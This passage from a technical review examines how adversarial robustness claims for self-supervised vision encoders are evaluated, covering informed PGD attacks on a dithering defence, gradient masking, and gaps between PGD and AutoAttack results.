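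Rounding has no useful gradient, which makes it harder for an informed attacker to use PGD. If a pixel value rises from 100 to 101, it still rounds to 127.5, so the gradient is zero. Belousov and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which rounds the image when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. They ran ten versions of the attack, using 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 levels and applying the rounding either at every step or with a probability of one half at each step. They reported the lowest accuracy among the ten.

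Attackers' knowledge of the defence cut accuracy by almost ten points when the defence used dithering to four levels without blur, but by only 2.2 points with three levels and blur. In the latter case, segmentation fell from 64.6 to 63.2 mIoU. Belousov and colleagues describe this as robustness under worst-case conditions.

Several results suggest that a stronger attack exists. Rounding the image at every step weakened the attack, in one case leaving the undefended encoder with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. Against three levels with blur, an attack that also used three levels with a probability of one half left 81.0% accuracy, so modelling the defender's exact setting worked less well than ignoring the filter. In depth estimation, the informed attack on this filter produced a slightly lower error than the uninformed one (0.79 against 0.80). An informed attacker can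 always fall back on the uninformed attack, so knowing the defence should never weaken the attack.

The description of the informed attack also covers only the rounding. Blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. If the attack left the blur out, the high scores in the last column for filters with blur are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who includes it, and the test of blur alone was hardly adaptive. The attack budget was small too, at less than half the 8/255 in the DINO benchmark.

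Even so, this is a better test than the other three defences received. The attacker had the encoder, the head and an approximation of part of the defence, and the experiment exposed a weakness in dithering without blur. Like any accuracy measured under attack, 77.3% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

### When the gradient misleads

An attack that includes the whole defence can still fail if the gradients it relies on carry no information. Researchers call this gradient masking. Harmful perturbations exist near the input, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Rounding is an obvious cause, but gradient masking can also arise by accident in an ordinary classifier.

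Suppose a classifier has two classes and a linear head, and the correct class leads by a margin of 2. The other class's probability is about 12%, so PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all of the head's weights and biases by 100 leaves every prediction the same, and the embedding can still move just as far before the prediction changes. But the margin is now 200, and the other class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point. Measured robustness goes up, although the classifier is just as easy to fool.

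An attack that needs no gradients, or one that rescales the margin, would still succeed here, and AutoAttack includes both. If robust accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, the PGD figure may partly reflect gradient masking.

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, RoCL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 39.54% under PGD to 23.38% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. RoCL trailed ACL by three points under PGD and by 16 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, DeACL's lead over AdvCL shrank from 3.1 points under PGD to 0.6 under AutoAttack.

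Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack because of concerns about masked gradients, but their results don't show that masking caused the gap. AutoAttack also uses other losses and adjusts its own step size, and either could find errors that a short run of PGD misses. Reporting its four attacks separately would help identify the cause. If Square Attack alone did more harm than PGD, masking would be the likely explanation. If most of the drop came from the PGD variant with the margin loss, cross-entropy would have been a poor objective.

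The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores also depends on how the network is trained after pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole RoCL network on attacked images with labels, it scored 51.35% under PGD and 47.88% under AutoAttack. This gap of about 3.5 points is much smaller than the frozen RoCL encoder's, and about the same as that of a network trained adversarially with labels from the start.

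The ranking of undefended encoders can also depend on the attack. In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the largest DINOv2 encoder was more accurate than the largest MoCo v3 encoder under PGD, but less accurate under AutoAttack. Part of DINOv2's lead under PGD at 1/255 came from the batch-normalisation layer in front of the classifier, which on average scaled MoCo's embeddings up and DINOv2's down. Removing this layer raised MoCo's accuracy under PGD from 6.0% to 11.3%, close to DINOv2's 12.1% with the layer, and lowered its clean accuracy by less than two points.
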